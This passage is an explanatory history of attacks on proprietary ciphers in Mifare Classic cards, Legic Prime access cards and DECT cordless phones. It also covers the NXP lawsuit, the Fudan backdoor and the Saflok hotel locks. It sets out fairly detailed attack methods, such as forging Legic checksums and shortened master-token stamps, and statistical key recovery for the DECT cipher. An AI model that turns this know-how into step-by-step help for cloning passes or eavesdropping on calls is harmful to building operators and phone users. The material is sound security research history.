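The first Radboud attack needed contact with a genuine reader or a recording of its communication. System integrators, the companies that install these cards, argued that somebody would notice an attacker at a ticket gate or an office entrance. The group responded with *Wirelessly Pickpocketing a Mifare Classic Card* (Garcia, van Rossum and colleagues, 2009), which presented four attacks that needed only a card. These relied on the parity bits and an error message. If an attacker sends a wrong answer whose parity bits happen to be right, the card replies with an encrypted error code. The unencrypted code is known, so the reply reveals four bits of keystream. *The Dark Side of Security by Obscurity* (Courtois, 2009) soon followed with a faster version.

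Manufacturers responded with hardened cards, which use properly random nonces and do not send the error code. These cards still had to work with the old readers, so they kept the cipher, the exchange of messages and the parity bits. Meijer and Verdult (2015) showed in *Ciphertext-only Cryptanalysis on Hardened Mifare Classic Cards* that these features were enough to recover a key. Each encrypted nonce comes with four parity bits, so about 12 nonces provide 48 constraints, on average enough to single out one 48-bit key. Trying every key would have taken their graphics card about a month. By collecting thousands of nonces and looking for statistical patterns, they reduced the search from 2^48 keys to about 2^30.

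Meijer and Verdult's attack requires the attacker to know one of the card's keys already. A card's memory is divided into sectors with separate keys, and Meijer and Verdult report that most installations left the default keys in unused sectors. They concluded that no repair to the card alone would work, because the remaining fault was in the protocol shared by cards and readers.

The table below separates the time an attacker spends in contact with the card or reader from the computing time afterwards. Several of the times come from *Brute Force Cryptanalysis of MIFARE Classic Cards on GPU* (Tezcan, 2017). The last row is an attack on a newer card from the Chinese manufacturer Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics, described in *MIFARE Classic: exposing the static encrypted nonce variant* (Teuwen, 2024).

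| Year | Source | Access needed | Contact time | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Garcia and colleagues | Genuine reader, no card | One or two attempts | Under 1 second |
| 2009 | Garcia, van Rossum and colleagues | Card only | About 15 minutes | About 1 minute |
| 2009 | Garcia, van Rossum and colleagues | Card only, one key known | Three attempts | Under 1 second |
| 2009 | Courtois | Card only | 3 minutes | Under 1 second |
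| 2013 | Attack on Taiwan's EasyCard 2.0 | Card only, with better nonces | 10–20 hours | 2–15 minutes |
| 2015 | Meijer and Verdult | Hardened card, one key known | 6–12 minutes | 5–10 minutes |
| 2017 | Tezcan | Original card only | Under 1 second | Up to 5 hours on one graphics card |
| 2017 | Tezcan | Hardened card, one key known | Under 1 second | Up to 7 hours on one graphics card |
| 2024 | Teuwen | Fudan FM11RF08S card only | A few minutes | Not given separately |

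Better nonces in the repaired cards raised the contact time from minutes to many hours in 2013, and it did not come back down until 2015. But the 2017 figures come from trying every key on a single graphics card, and no repair that keeps a 48-bit key can prevent that.

### NXP v. Radboud University

On the afternoon the cloned card worked, Jacobs phoned the university's chairman, who came over and watched it open the door. According to Garcia and Jacobs, government cryptographers checked the result that Saturday, the group told NXP on Sunday, and the Netherlands tightened access to sensitive buildings that weekend. The interior minister informed Parliament on 12 March, and the university held a press conference the same day. The researchers withheld the technical details until a conference in October. They thought six months was enough time for operators to review their security and add safeguards,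 though not to replace every card.

NXP wanted the researchers to wait until 2010 to publish. After the conference had accepted the paper, an NXP director wrote to Jacobs on 25 June demanding its withdrawal and warning that NXP would hold those responsible liable for the damage. The university's leaders feared claims of hundreds of millions, enough to close the institution, but they refused to withdraw the paper and offered mediation. NXP declined and sued both the university and Jacobs personally in the district court in Arnhem. The court temporarily banned the researchers from speaking, according to Computable's *krakers ov chipkaart mogen publiceren* (2008), and heard the case behind closed doors on 10 July.

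NXP argued that publication would infringe its intellectual property and help criminals, harming the company and its customers. The university relied on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. It added that a ban would protect a company selling a faulty product and leave the public with a false sense of security.

The judge refused the ban on 18 July. EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip* summarizes the reasoning. A court may restrict expression only to meet a convincingly demonstrated pressing social need, and NXP had not demonstrated one. The court also found that the university had acted with due care and that publishing the results served an important interest, because people who knew about the chip's faults could take measures against them. TechRadar's *TFL responds to Oyster hack ruling* quotes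 the court as attributing NXP's losses to "the production and sale of a chip that appears to have shortcomings".

The court issued this ruling in summary proceedings, the Dutch procedure for urgent cases, and NXP did not appeal, so no higher court examined the reasoning. The six-month delay and the early warning to NXP probably helped the university, since the judge gave weight to its care. Garcia and Jacobs suspect that NXP sued mainly so that it could tell its customers it had tried everything. They also report that an NXP security specialist rang Jacobs on the evening of the ruling to congratulate him. Volkswagen later had more success seeking an injunction over a car-key cipher.

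### How the transport operators responded

In the Netherlands, the trouble started before the Radboud team had broken any cryptography. On 14 January 2008, television news showed Roel Verdult, then a student, walking in and out of the Rotterdam metro with the Ghost. The device was imitating a Mifare Ultralight, a disposable ticket with no encryption. People often missed the distinction between the Ultralight and the Classic. A spokeswoman for Trans Link Systems, which ran the OV-chipkaart, maintained that nothing was wrong with the system.

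After the Berlin talk, Trans Link had asked the research institute TNO to assess the Mifare Classic. At the end of February, TNO advised replacing the cards within two years. It thought that criminals would not profit from transit fraud and that manipulating cards took advanced equipment, though this last opinion lasted only about a week. The transport ministry then consulted Royal Holloway, part of the University of London, which recommended in April that replacement begin at once, using open designs and independent reviews. After surviving a vote of no confidence over the affair, the junior transport minister made Trans Link draw up a migration plan for Royal Holloway to approve.

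Supporters of the Dutch card had pointed out that London's Oyster card used the same chip without trouble. In mid-April, three of the Radboud researchers travelled to London to test this. They recovered the keys to more than 20 memory sectors, paid for a trip with an Oyster card, restored its old balance and travelled again.

Restoring a balance on the card does not change the operator's own records. Garcia and colleagues noted that both Oyster and the OV-chipkaart had central systems that recorded transactions and checked them for signs of fraud, though they doubted that these systems could cope. Out-Law reported that, after the ruling, NXP promised to send customers advice on detecting altered cards and said that some customers would need years to change their systems.

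By early 2014, when Garcia and Jacobs wrote their account, operators in both countries had made plans to replace the cards. Many transport systems elsewhere had adopted cards based on AES, though most were still phasing out their old ones. The Dutch system had moved to a new version of the Mifare Classic that kept the same cipher but had better random numbers, which stopped the fastest card-only attack but not the slower ones. The system was detecting and blocking a few dozen manipulated cards a day, and fraud was much lower than it had been with paper tickets, when stations had no gates.

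Replacing the Mifare Classic with a newer chip did not guarantee security either. In October 2011, researchers broke the security of one of its successors, the DESFire MF3ICD40, according to a Dutch factsheet on access passes, *kwetsbaarheden mifare classic chips in toegangspassen*.

### A backdoor in compatible cards

Schneier on Security's *Why Being Open about Security Makes Us All Safer* (2008) pointed out soon after the Arnhem ruling that a Chinese company already sold a chip compatible with Mifare Classic. Teuwen, a researcher at the French security company Quarkslab, identifies Fudan as the leading maker of such unlicensed chips and found that a patent application Fudan filed in 2001 appears to describe the Crypto1 protocol. If so, at least one competitor understood part of NXP's secret design six years before the Berlin talk.

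Fudan released the FM11RF08S around 2020 as an improved card that resisted every known card-only attack. The 2015 attack fails because it needs many different encrypted nonces, and the card always sends the same one when an attacker who knows one key asks for access to another sector.

Teuwen tried undocumented commands, and the card responded to one of them. This command gave access to a backdoor that bypasses the owner's keys and is protected by its own key. He had meanwhile found a new attack that works when the same key is used in several places. It recovered the backdoor key because Fudan had given every FM11RF08S the same one. Anyone who knows this key can recover all the owner's keys after a few minutes with the card, even if the owner has given each card different ones.

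The previous generation, the FM11RF08, had a similar backdoor with a different key. SecurityWeek reports that this second key also works on other Fudan models and on some old cards from NXP and Infineon. In September, Quarkslab (2024) added a third key, specific to one more Fudan chip. The company urged users to check their systems, since many probably did not know who made the chips their suppliers had sold them.

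None of this work involved a microscope. The backdoor relied on a single secret key in a product that millions of people could buy, so one successful attack exposed the whole product line. The discovery also shows the limits of upgrading to a more secure version of the same card, since customers who chose the FM11RF08S for its resistance to attack also got a new weakness.

### Hotel locks and the cards still in use

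In March 2024 Ian Carroll, Lennert Wouters and other researchers disclosed Unsaflok, a way to open Saflok hotel locks, which are made by the Swiss company dormakaba. One pair of forged keycards could open every room in a hotel. Schneier on Security's *Security Vulnerability in Saflok's RFID-Based Keycard Locks* (2024) puts the number of affected doors at 3 million, in 13,000 properties across 131 countries.

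The Mifare Classic was only part of the problem with dormakaba's hotel locks. In a statement quoted in Security Management's *Security Vulnerability Allows Attackers Unlock Hotel Rooms*, dormakaba attributed the flaw to two of its own algorithms, one that generated the Mifare keys for its cards and one that encrypted the data on them a second time. According to an FAQ carried by Zeus News, other makers' locks that use Mifare Classic cards do not have this flaw, but the card should not be used where security matters. A secure card would have made it much harder for an attacker to read the data that dormakaba's encryption was supposed to protect.

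By March 2024, hotels had updated 36 per cent of the vulnerable locks, according to Kaspersky's *Unsaflok*. The roughly 1.9 million doors not yet updated still used Mifare Classic keycards, since the update replaces them with a different type.

The evidence suggests that Mifare Classic is still widely used, especially for doors, but there does not seem to be a public count of how many systems use it in 2026. In 2008 NXP put the number of cards in use at about 200 million. Meijer and Verdult still called it the world's most widely deployed contactless smartcard in 2015, and listed ministries, banks, prisons and nuclear power stations among its users. Teuwen wrote in 2024 that it remained very popular because replacing the infrastructure is expensive. Fudan would also have had little reason to develop a new compatible chip around 2020 if demand had disappeared.

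### Disclosure, design and delay

NXP was partly right about what would follow publication. It had argued that exploiting the algorithm took considerable expertise, but would take little if attack software and equipment reached the public. Researchers have since released working tools, so copying a card now takes far less skill than it did in 2007. A six-month delay could not prevent this for operators who needed years to replace their cards.

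A ban on the Radboud paper would not have delayed attacks for long. Nohl's team already had the complete cipher, and Plötz was writing it up. Fudan was selling its compatible chip. The keys were too short even by the standards of the 1990s, and the Radboud group's first attack had not required knowledge of the cipher. Garcia and Jacobs also doubt that they were the first to find the weaknesses, since criminals or intelligence agencies would have had good reason to keep such a discovery secret, but they offer no evidence that anyone found them earlier.

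The measured harm is small. TNO was right that transit fraud would not attract organized crime, and Dutch figures from 2014 suggest that central monitoring dealt with most of the remaining fraud. A building's access system, by contrast, may have no balance to check, and a good copy of a pass looks like the original. There are therefore no useful figures on copied building passes, the most serious risk from disclosure.

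The weak design is easier to excuse in 1994 than in 2007, because in 1994 space on the chip was scarce and AES did not yet exist. Garcia and Jacobs put more blame on what followed. They argue that the card sold well, so its maker had no incentive to look at it critically, and they believe that by March 2008 hardly anyone left at NXP knew how it worked inside. Buyers could not judge the product because they had no way to examine it. Courtois calls this a market failure that disclosure can help correct by informing customers and giving manufacturers a reason to act.

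It did so only partly. The operators who took the warning most seriously changed to better ciphers within a few years, and for them disclosure mainly meant an early replacement. Others bought repaired versions of the same card, so it was still a target in 2015 and 2024. If NXP had obtained its delay until 2010, these customers would have been no better prepared. When the Saflok researchers disclosed their findings, the weaknesses of the card used in those 3 million doors had been public for more than 15 years.

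## Legic Prime: an access card with no secret key

Legic Prime is a contactless access card that the Swiss company Legic released in 1992. Unlike the Mifare Classic, whose secret key was too short, it had no secret key. SRLabs' *Legic Prime RFID cards rely on obscurity* lists military installations, government departments, power plants and airports among the places in Europe that used it. Some organisations also used it for small payments, for example in canteens.

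Legic disclosed less than NXP had. It had published technical details of only the lowest radio layers, which it had submitted unsuccessfully for inclusion in an international standard. It also made cards and readers hard to buy. The first public account of how the system worked was *Legic Prime* (Plötz and Nohl, 2009), a talk on 28 December 2009 at the Berlin congress where they had presented Crypto1 two years earlier. *Peeling Away Layers of an RFID Security System* (Plötz and Nohl, 2011) then set out the full analysis.

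They opened the chip to read its circuit while also studying the system from outside as a black box. They considered reading the circuit more laborious than black-box analysis but almost certain to reveal the secret functions.

### Learning the protocol from recordings

Plötz and Nohl did the black-box work with a genuine Legic reader and a Proxmark3, a radio tool that can eavesdrop on contactless cards or imitate a card or reader. They found the command that makes the reader request a card's ID and sent it repeatedly to collect recordings.

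Each exchange began with a seven-bit number from the reader. Whenever that number repeated, so did the reader's later messages and the replies of any one card. This suggested a stream cipher with the seven-bit number as its seed. The first bit was always 1, which left only 2^6 = 64 possible seeds. These were not equally likely, and one came up about once in 10 exchanges instead of once in 64.

The card sent no random number of its own. An attacker could therefore record an exchange that used the common seed and replay the card's side of it at a door, with roughly a 10 per cent chance of success each time. Ten attempts would give about a 65 per cent chance of opening the door.

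Two recordings with the same seed also share a keystream, so XORing them cancels it and leaves the difference between the two cards' data. The slides show this with invented values for two cards with the hexadecimal IDs 3e 17 44 3e and 3e 58 b8 79. XORing the IDs gives 00 4f fc 47.

| Reply | First card | Second card | XOR of the two | Matching ID byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b11 | b11 | 000 | First (00) |
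| 2 | 63f | f78 | 947 | Fourth (47) |
| 3 | df3 | 50f | 8fc | Third (fc) |
| 4 | 10d | f42 | e4f | Second (4f) |

The last two digits of each result match one byte of the difference between the IDs, so each reply carries one byte of the ID. The remaining digit looked like a checksum, which a receiver uses to detect transmission errors.

This kind of checksum is linear, meaning that flipping a particular data bit always flips the same checksum bits, whatever the rest of the message contains. Plötz and Nohl flipped one data bit in a replayed message and tried the 16 possible changes to the checksum until the reader accepted one. Doing this for all eight data bits took at most 8 × 16 = 128 attempts, after which they could alter any byte. They got past a second checksum, which covered the whole ID, in a similar way and could then imitate a card with any ID.

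The request for the ID consisted of five commands, each reading one byte of memory. By changing the address in a recorded command, the researchers could read any other byte. They copied a whole 256-byte card in four seconds, including data that its owner had deleted or marked as read-protected.

### Tracing the whole chip

They polished and photographed the chip as they had the Mifare Classic. Their image-analysis tools, Degate, recognised repeated gates and helped trace the wires, which the team had followed by eye on the earlier chip. The Legic tag had only about 500 gates, compared with around 10,000 on the Mifare Classic. Fewer than 100 of the Legic gates formed the keystream generator. Tracing the whole digital circuit took two weeks. Plötz and Nohl put Degate and the finished circuit online.

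The researchers traced the complete circuit, which they had never done for the Mifare Classic, so they could rule out a stronger mechanism elsewhere on the chip. SRLabs, Nohl's research company, calls the keystream generator the only security algorithm they found, and it had no input for a key. Consistent with this, a keystream recorded from one card worked with every other card and reader in the experiments.

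The generator consists of two linear feedback shift registers, one with seven cells and one with eight, and a selector that outputs one of eight bits at each step. The seven-cell register starts with the seed, and the eight-cell register starts with the seed followed by a 1, so the common seed 1010101 fills them with 1010101 and 10101011.

The paper states that the keystream repeats after 2^15 − 1 = 32,767 bits. That would be correct for a single register of 15 cells, but two separate registers repeat slightly sooner:

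- The seven-cell register has a cycle of at most 2^7 − 1 = 127 steps.
- The eight-cell register has a cycle of at most 2^8 − 1 = 255 steps.
- Together they repeat after at most 127 × 255 = 32,385 steps.

At one bit every 99.1 microseconds, the keystream repeats after about 3.2 seconds. Because the registers' cycle lengths, 127 and 255, have no common factor, the registers pass through every combination of their non-zero states before repeating. All 64 seeds therefore produce the same repeating keystream, starting at different points.

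### Fourteen hours without a microscope

Plötz and Nohl also recovered the keystream without opening a chip. The generator keeps running between messages, so the card decodes a command sent slightly later with a different part of the keystream. The card replies only if the first bit of the decoded command is the code for "read", so each attempt revealed one bit of keystream. To get the next bit, they switched the card off, started again with the same seed and waited one step longer.

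They estimated that recording the complete loop would take about 14 hours and 4 kilobytes of storage. Most of that time is spent waiting, because the average delay before a command is half the loop, or 1.6 seconds, and 32,385 × 1.6 seconds is a little over 14 hours. The slides also mention a slower attack that takes four days and 80 kilobytes, which is about what it would take to record one second of keystream separately for each of the 64 seeds.

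Anyone with the complete recording could imitate any card or reader, so this attack did not need the photographs. Knowing the circuit made the 14 hours of measurement unnecessary, because a computer could calculate any part of the keystream immediately. But the researchers still had to work out how the seed entered the registers, which they did by trying the obvious possibilities until one reproduced the keystream they had measured from outside. They could then decode all their earlier recordings and send many commands in one session, which cut the time to copy a card from four seconds to 0.69 seconds.

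The two weeks of tracing and the 14 hours of measurement are not directly comparable, because the 14 hours exclude the work of understanding the protocol. The researchers also would not have known in advance that the loop was so short without the circuit.

### Rules that only official readers enforced

The card itself only prevented changes to its ID and ensured that a two-byte field could only count down. Legic's official readers enforced everything else, including read and write protection, by checking markers stored on the card, which a home-made reader could ignore. The card's security therefore depended partly on Legic's control over who could buy a reader, and that control stopped helping once people could build their own.

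The other layers of protection added little. The card scrambled its stored data by XORing every byte with a checksum of its ID, but that checksum was on the card, where anyone could read it. Authorising a new reader took about 15 seconds, although the reader needed only a few bytes. Plötz and Nohl remark that the delay gave the illusion that "something profound" was happening.

### Authority by prefix

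Legic's main selling point was its system of master tokens, special cards that give readers their permissions and create new cards. LEGIC (2008) contrasted this physical token with the passwords that other systems used. Each token carries an identifier called a stamp, which Legic's website described as a "unique genetic code". The stamp grows by at least one byte at each level of the hierarchy, as in this invented example from the paper:

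| Level | Stamp |
|---|---|
| Legic or a licensed partner | 5B |
| Company that installs the system | 5B AD |
| Customer | 5B AD C0 |
| Customer's Berlin site | 5B AD C0 DE |

A reader authorised for 5B AD C0 accepts every stamp that begins with those three bytes, including the Berlin site's. A shorter stamp therefore carries more authority. But the stamps were not secret, and anyone who read the Berlin stamp could remove its last byte to get the customer's stamp, or its last two bytes to get the installer's.

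The countdown field prevented one version of this attack. In a master token, the field's upper byte must equal 252 minus the length of the stamp, so a four-byte stamp requires 248. Shortening the stamp to three bytes would mean raising that byte to 249, but the field cannot count up. However, the field on a blank card starts at 255, so an attacker can write a token of any level to a blank card instead of altering an existing one.

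While experimenting with an imitation token, Plötz and Nohl accidentally made one with a stamp of length zero, which matches every other stamp. With it, an official reader would read and create data for any Legic Prime customer. An attacker also didn't need to work out how each customer's data was arranged, because the customer's own software could do it. The system refused zero-length stamps on tokens that permanently authorise readers, and stamps shorter than two bytes on tokens that create other tokens, but an attacker could still forge both kinds with slightly longer stamps.

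### A hierarchy that works in one direction

Plötz and Nohl did not object to the idea of a hierarchy. They proposed deriving each stamp from the one above it with a cryptographic hash function, which is easy to calculate but impractical to reverse:

stamp of child = Hash(stamp of parent, description of child)

The installer would hash its own stamp together with the customer's name to produce the customer's stamp, and the customer would do the same for its Berlin site. Someone who extracted the Berlin stamp could derive stamps for lower levels but could not calculate the customer's. The stamps would also serve as secret keys for a standard cipher such as AES, so cards and readers could prove they held a stamp without transmitting it. The paper traces the use of hash trees for such hierarchies to 1988.

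The stamps would have to be much longer than four bytes, because an attacker could try all 4.3 billion four-byte values. With this repair, Legic could still derive the keys of every customer below it, as could anyone who stole its stamp. Plötz and Nohl, who proposed the repair, question whether one company should have that much control over its customers' systems.

Hashing would not stop someone from copying a master token either. A token passes all its authority to a reader it has never been used with before, without requiring a PIN, so a device posing as a reader could take the same information. Plötz and Nohl thought Legic's newer card, Advant, probably had this problem too, although they had not analysed it.

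### What the secrecy had hidden

The Mifare Classic's key length was public, but Legic's customers had no such figure by which to judge their card. The company called its scheme "Legic Encryption" and presented the lack of passwords as an advantage. Secrecy therefore hid the card's lack of real cryptography for 17 years, during which buyers installed it at some of the sites that most needed protection.

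This was also the worst case under Kerckhoffs's principle, because the card had no key that customers could change once the design was public.

Legic's chief executive, Klaus Klosa, told SecureIDNews (*Deciphering the German airport hack*, 2010) that Legic Prime's security method reflected what contactless chips could do in 1992, and acknowledged that such methods were "based on keeping the algorithms which are used secret". The hardware of 1992 partly justifies the design, since even a cipher as small as Crypto1 might have nearly doubled the size of a 500-gate tag. But it does not explain why high-security sites still relied on the card in 2009, at least five years after Legic had introduced Advant with AES.

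### The airport dispute

In January 2010 a German television programme investigated Legic Prime at airports. DW's *Airport Security* (2010) reported that the airports in Hamburg, Berlin-Tegel, Stuttgart, Dresden and Hannover used the system, and that hackers from the Chaos Computer Club covertly read employees' cards and entered a restricted area at Hamburg. SecureIDNews, citing a German security website, reported that this might be exaggerated and that the journalists had only discussed how someone could get in. Hamburg's spokeswoman said staff normally also had to show identification and pass a security check.

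Stuttgart said it was safe because it stored no data on its employees' cards. Storing no data would not have stopped a device that imitated a card completely, including its ID.

Legic advised customers to add a second check, such as a PIN, video monitoring or biometrics. Hamburg alone would have needed 15,000 new cards to replace its existing ones. Plötz and Nohl suggested some interim measures, such as a digital signature linking each card's ID to its owner's record. This would stop an attacker from copying the data to another genuine card, but not from using a device that imitated the original ID.

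In December 2009, the researchers released software for reading the cards but withheld the part that imitated them, warning that others could easily work it out. By the next summer, Plötz and Nohl reported in *Legic Prime*, a later version of the talk, that others had done so and that software for writing to the cards was also available. Withholding the imitation software had therefore given operators about six months at most.

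### Still on the door in 2026

Legic kept using master tokens. In 2010 it announced a version that used certified hardware and, according to SecurityInformed's *LEGIC presents chips for access control readers at Security 2010* (2010), let customers define their own keys. In a brochure, LEGIC (2011) counted more than 100,000 installations using master tokens and still advertised the tokens as an alternative to "easily compromised passwords".

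For customers who could not replace everything at once, Legic introduced a chip that works as both an Advant card and a Prime card. SourceSecurity's *CTC* notes that old Prime readers can use its Prime memory without any changes. LEGIC's *Flexible Migration und skalierbare Sicherheit* (2020) still promoted the chip as a way to upgrade one area at a time. This spreads the cost, but the new chip does not make a door with a Prime reader any safer.

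Legic does not seem to have published an end-of-sale notice for Prime, and there is no public count of the systems still using it. *RFID security 2026*, by ZMI, a German seller of access control systems, lists Prime among the outdated technologies that many existing systems still use. dormakaba's *Security vulnerability* warns that someone without technical expertise can copy a Legic Prime card in less than a minute with free tools. Both companies profit from selling replacements, but their warnings match what Plötz and Nohl had shown by 2009.

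## The DECT cordless-phone cipher: the same answer by two routes

DECT (Digital Enhanced Cordless Telecommunications) is one of the most common radio standards for cordless phones. It also connects baby monitors, payment terminals and alarm systems. Tews (2012), in *DECT Security Analysis*, puts sales at more than 800 million devices worldwide. The same researchers recovered the DECT cipher both by experimenting on a working phone chip and by reading the circuit from the silicon, so the case gives an idea of what a maker would have gained by blocking only one of these methods.

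ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, completed the DECT standard in 1992 and published everything except two algorithms. One authenticates phones and base stations and produces the keys for calls. The other, the DECT Standard Cipher (DSC), encrypts the calls. Manufacturers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to obtain the two algorithms.

The authentication algorithm became public before the cipher, the DSC. Tews and others in the deDECTed.org project recovered the algorithm from software, and *Attacks on the DECT authentication mechanisms* (Lucks, Schuler and colleagues, 2009) published it. The researchers found no software version of the DSC, so they had to recover it from hardware.

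### What the patent disclosed and what it left out

Nohl, Tews and Weinmann (2010), in *Cryptanalysis of the DECT Standard Cipher*, started from a patent that the telecoms company Alcatel had applied for in 1994, *Data ciphering device* (Alvarez Alvarez). The patent covers a way to run the cipher on less battery power, not the cipher itself. An ordinary circuit needed 128 clock cycles to load the key material and another 120 to mix it. The new one loaded 16 bits at a time and did the mixing in 20 cycles. These figures make sense only to a reader who knows the cipher's general structure, so the patent describes it.

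| Part of the cipher | In the patent | How the team found the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Registers | Four, with 17, 19, 21 and 23 cells | Nothing missing |
| Feedback | Symbols only | Loaded chosen states and advanced the registers |
| Clocking | Three registers move two or three cells per output bit, the fourth always three | Flipped single bits and watched how far the registers moved |
| Output function | Uses bits from three registers and the previous output bit | Flipped single bits and watched the keystream |
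| Start-up | 128 bits go in, then 40 blank rounds | Tried the possible bit and byte orders |

For the missing parts, Alvarez Alvarez refers to functions "defined by the algorithm" and labels the feedback of the four registers T1 to T4. The patent says that the feedback comes from primitive polynomials, which give a register its longest possible cycle, but that still leaves 7,710 possibilities for the shortest register and about 6 billion billion combinations for all four. Nobody could have decrypted a call from the patent alone, but it told the researchers what to look for.

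### Experiments on a working chip

The deDECTed.org project was already using a phone chip from National Semiconductor. Nohl and colleagues found that this chip had instructions for loading any state into the cipher and storing the state afterwards. It could also advance the cipher either regularly, as when loading a key, or irregularly, as when encrypting. With these instructions, they could work out each missing part separately.

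The regular mode revealed the feedback. The DSC's registers use the Galois arrangement, in which a 1 leaving the register flips several cells, called taps. One well-chosen state is enough to find them. If the 17-cell register contains a 1 in cell 0 and zeros everywhere else, after one step the 1 has left and the taps, cells 5 and 16, contain 1s.

For the clocking rules, the team loaded states containing few 1s, switched to the irregular mode and flipped one bit at a time. If a flip made a register move three cells instead of two, that bit belonged to its rule. Each rule turned out to be an XOR of three bits:

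| Register | Taps | Moves three cells instead of two when this XOR is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| R1, 17 cells | 5, 16 | R4 cell 0, R2 cell 9, R3 cell 10 |
| R2, 19 cells | 2, 3, 12, 18 | R4 cell 1, R1 cell 8, R3 cell 10 |
| R3, 21 cells | 1, 20 | R4 cell 2, R1 cell 8, R2 cell 9 |
| R4, 23 cells | 8, 22 | Always moves three |

The output function took the most work because the team could not read the keystream directly from the chip. They changed the software on one device so that it sent frames full of zeros, and had a second device "decrypt" these frames from a state they had chosen. XORing zeros with the keystream gives the keystream. They then flipped each bit of the state in turn, much as the Radboud group did with Crypto1, and looked for changes in the first bit of output.

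Each output bit depended only on the two lowest cells of each of R1, R2 and R3 and on the previous output bit. These seven bits have only 128 combinations, so the team could record the output for all of them. Tews entered the results into Sage, a free mathematics program, which turned them into a formula with 14 terms.

### The silicon route

In a single sentence on the second route, Nohl and colleagues write that they recovered the cipher, including its output function, from silicon in parallel with the experiments, using the techniques they had used on Crypto1. They also thank Starbug, who had worked on the Mifare Classic, for his silicon work. They include no photographs of the chip, no gate count and no figures for time or cost, and they don't say which route finished first. Tews's thesis describes the experiments at more length, but on the silicon work it adds only that Starbug took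 part.

Neither work describes a comparison of the two results, but both present a single version of the cipher, so the routes presumably agreed. In 2015, other researchers used this version to recover keys from real calls on phones of several brands. This is stronger evidence that the version is correct, because a wrong tap or a missing term would have made the recovery impossible.

A maker could have blocked the experiments by leaving out the instructions for loading and storing states, and could have made the photographs harder to read by disguising the gates. Neither measure would have protected against the other route, so the DSC was only as well hidden as the easier route allowed. For this chip, the experiments needed no laboratory. It is hard to say how far the team would have got without the load and store instructions.

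### Why 40 blank rounds were too few

The DSC takes a 64-bit key and a 35-bit initialization vector, a number that changes with every frame so that each frame gets a different keystream. The cipher loads both into all four registers one bit at a time. It then runs 40 blank rounds, discarding the output, before it produces keystream.

Nohl and colleagues compare it with A5/1, the cipher of the GSM mobile phone system, which the same organisation had standardized five years earlier:

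| | A5/1 | DSC |
|---|---|---|
| Registers | 3 | 4 |
| State | 64 bits | 81 bits |
| Output function | Linear | Non-linear |
| Bits feeding the output | 3 | 7 |
| Blank rounds | 100 | 40 |

By most of these measures the DSC is the stronger cipher. The last row undoes much of that advantage.

While the key is loading, the registers move one cell at a time, so every cell ends up holding the XOR of a known selection of key bits and vector bits. An attacker who knew how far each register moved after that could still work out which bits are combined in each cell. The attacker doesn't know these distances but can guess them. A register moves two or three cells in each of the 40 blank rounds, so it moves between 80 and 120 cells in total, and totals near 100 are much more common than the extremes.

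The simplest attack looks at the second keystream bit, which comes after 41 choices, and assumes that R1, R2 and R3 have each moved 103 cells:

- For one register, the probability is C(41, 21) ÷ 2^41 ≈ 0.1224, where C(41, 21) counts the ways to pick 21 of the 41 choices.
- For all three, it is 0.1224³ ≈ 0.0018, or about 1 in 545.

With 100 blank rounds, as in A5/1, the same calculation gives about 1 in 2,000.

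One correct guess in 545 is enough because the attacker can repeat the guess over many frames. Six register bits feed the output. Each is the XOR of a part that depends on the vector, which the attacker can calculate, and a part that depends on the key, which is the same in every frame. The six key parts have 64 possible values. For each frame, the attacker gives a vote to every value that fits the observed keystream, which is about half of them. The right value gets a vote whenever the guess about movement is correct and about half the time otherwise, so over enough frames it collects the most votes. Its six bits give six equations about the key, which leaves 2^58 keys to try instead of 2^64.

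That is still too many for a PC, so the full attack makes 42,875 guesses about movement and uses 19 bits of keystream. It produces 108 equations and ranks them by how reliable they look. The top 30 leave about 17 billion (2^34) keys. Calculating the equations took about 20 minutes on a 16-core server, and a gaming graphics card could then search the remaining keys in under two minutes.

The attack fails if any of the 30 equations is wrong, so success depends heavily on the amount of keystream. In simulations, Nohl and colleagues found the key in 1 per cent of attempts with 16,384 keystreams, 48 per cent with 32,768 and 95 per cent with 49,152.

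### Getting enough keystream

The attacker can get keystream from any predictable message. Some base stations, for example, send the phone an updated call timer every second, split over five frames. This gives the attacker five keystreams per second, so collecting 32,768 takes about 1 hour 50 minutes, longer than most calls.

An attacker can collect keystreams faster from voice because the base station sends 100 frames per second and silence encodes as a string of 1s. But voice data uses the keystream only from the 41st bit onwards, after the registers have made about twice as many choices. The best guess about their movement is then right only about once in 1,500 frames, and Nohl and colleagues needed 75,000 keystreams for a 50 per cent success rate. They call adding rounds the simplest improvement, but this result suggests roughly how little extra blank rounds would have helped, since doubling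 the number of choices only multiplied the number of keystreams needed by two to three.

Two later papers reduced it again. Weiner, Tews and colleagues (2010), in *FPGA Implementation of an Improved Attack Against the DECT Standard Cipher*, estimated how likely each equation was to be wrong, instead of relying on all of them being right, and searched the most promising groups of keys first. Coisel and Sanchez (2015), in *Improved Cryptanalysis of the DECT Standard Cipher*, evaluated the six bits together across neighbouring positions, which let them discard contradictory candidates early. They also noticed that the output function is slightly biased. If the guess is wrong for only one register, the output bit still matches 56.25 per cent of the time instead of 50.

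| Attack (simulated) | Data | Keystreams | Recording time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nohl and colleagues | Control messages | 32,768 | 1 h 50 min | 48% |
| Nohl and colleagues | Voice | 75,000 | 12.5 min | 50% |
| Weiner and colleagues | Control messages | 32,768 | 1 h 50 min | 90% |
| Coisel and Sanchez | Control messages | 8,192 | 27 min | 55% |
| Coisel and Sanchez | Voice | 16,384 | Just under 3 min | 36% |
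| Coisel and Sanchez | Voice | 32,768 | 5.5 min | 82% |

The 90 per cent success rate in the third row required searching 2^42 keys, 256 times as many as in the first row. The original attack succeeded in 71 per cent of cases when searching the same number of keys.

Coisel and Sanchez also attacked real calls. They assumed that the voice channel carried only silence, which predicted about 90 per cent of its bits correctly. Despite the errors, every attempt with about 65,000 keystreams, or 11 minutes of recording, found the key. These calls were mostly silent, so an attack on an ordinary conversation would probably take longer.

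Many eavesdroppers would not have needed to recover the cipher. Tews reports that a student who examined 36 DECT devices found 14 that did not encrypt calls by default. McHardy, Schuler and Tews (2011), in *Interactive decryption of DECT phone calls*, showed that even a perfect cipher would not have protected the others. They recorded an encrypted call, then imitated the base station and replayed its opening messages, which made the phone reuse the same key and initialization vectors. This time the phone encrypted only 1s, so its transmissions revealed the keystream of the earlier call. The attack recovered about 5 seconds of the phone's side of the conversation every 14 seconds.

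### Replacing the cipher

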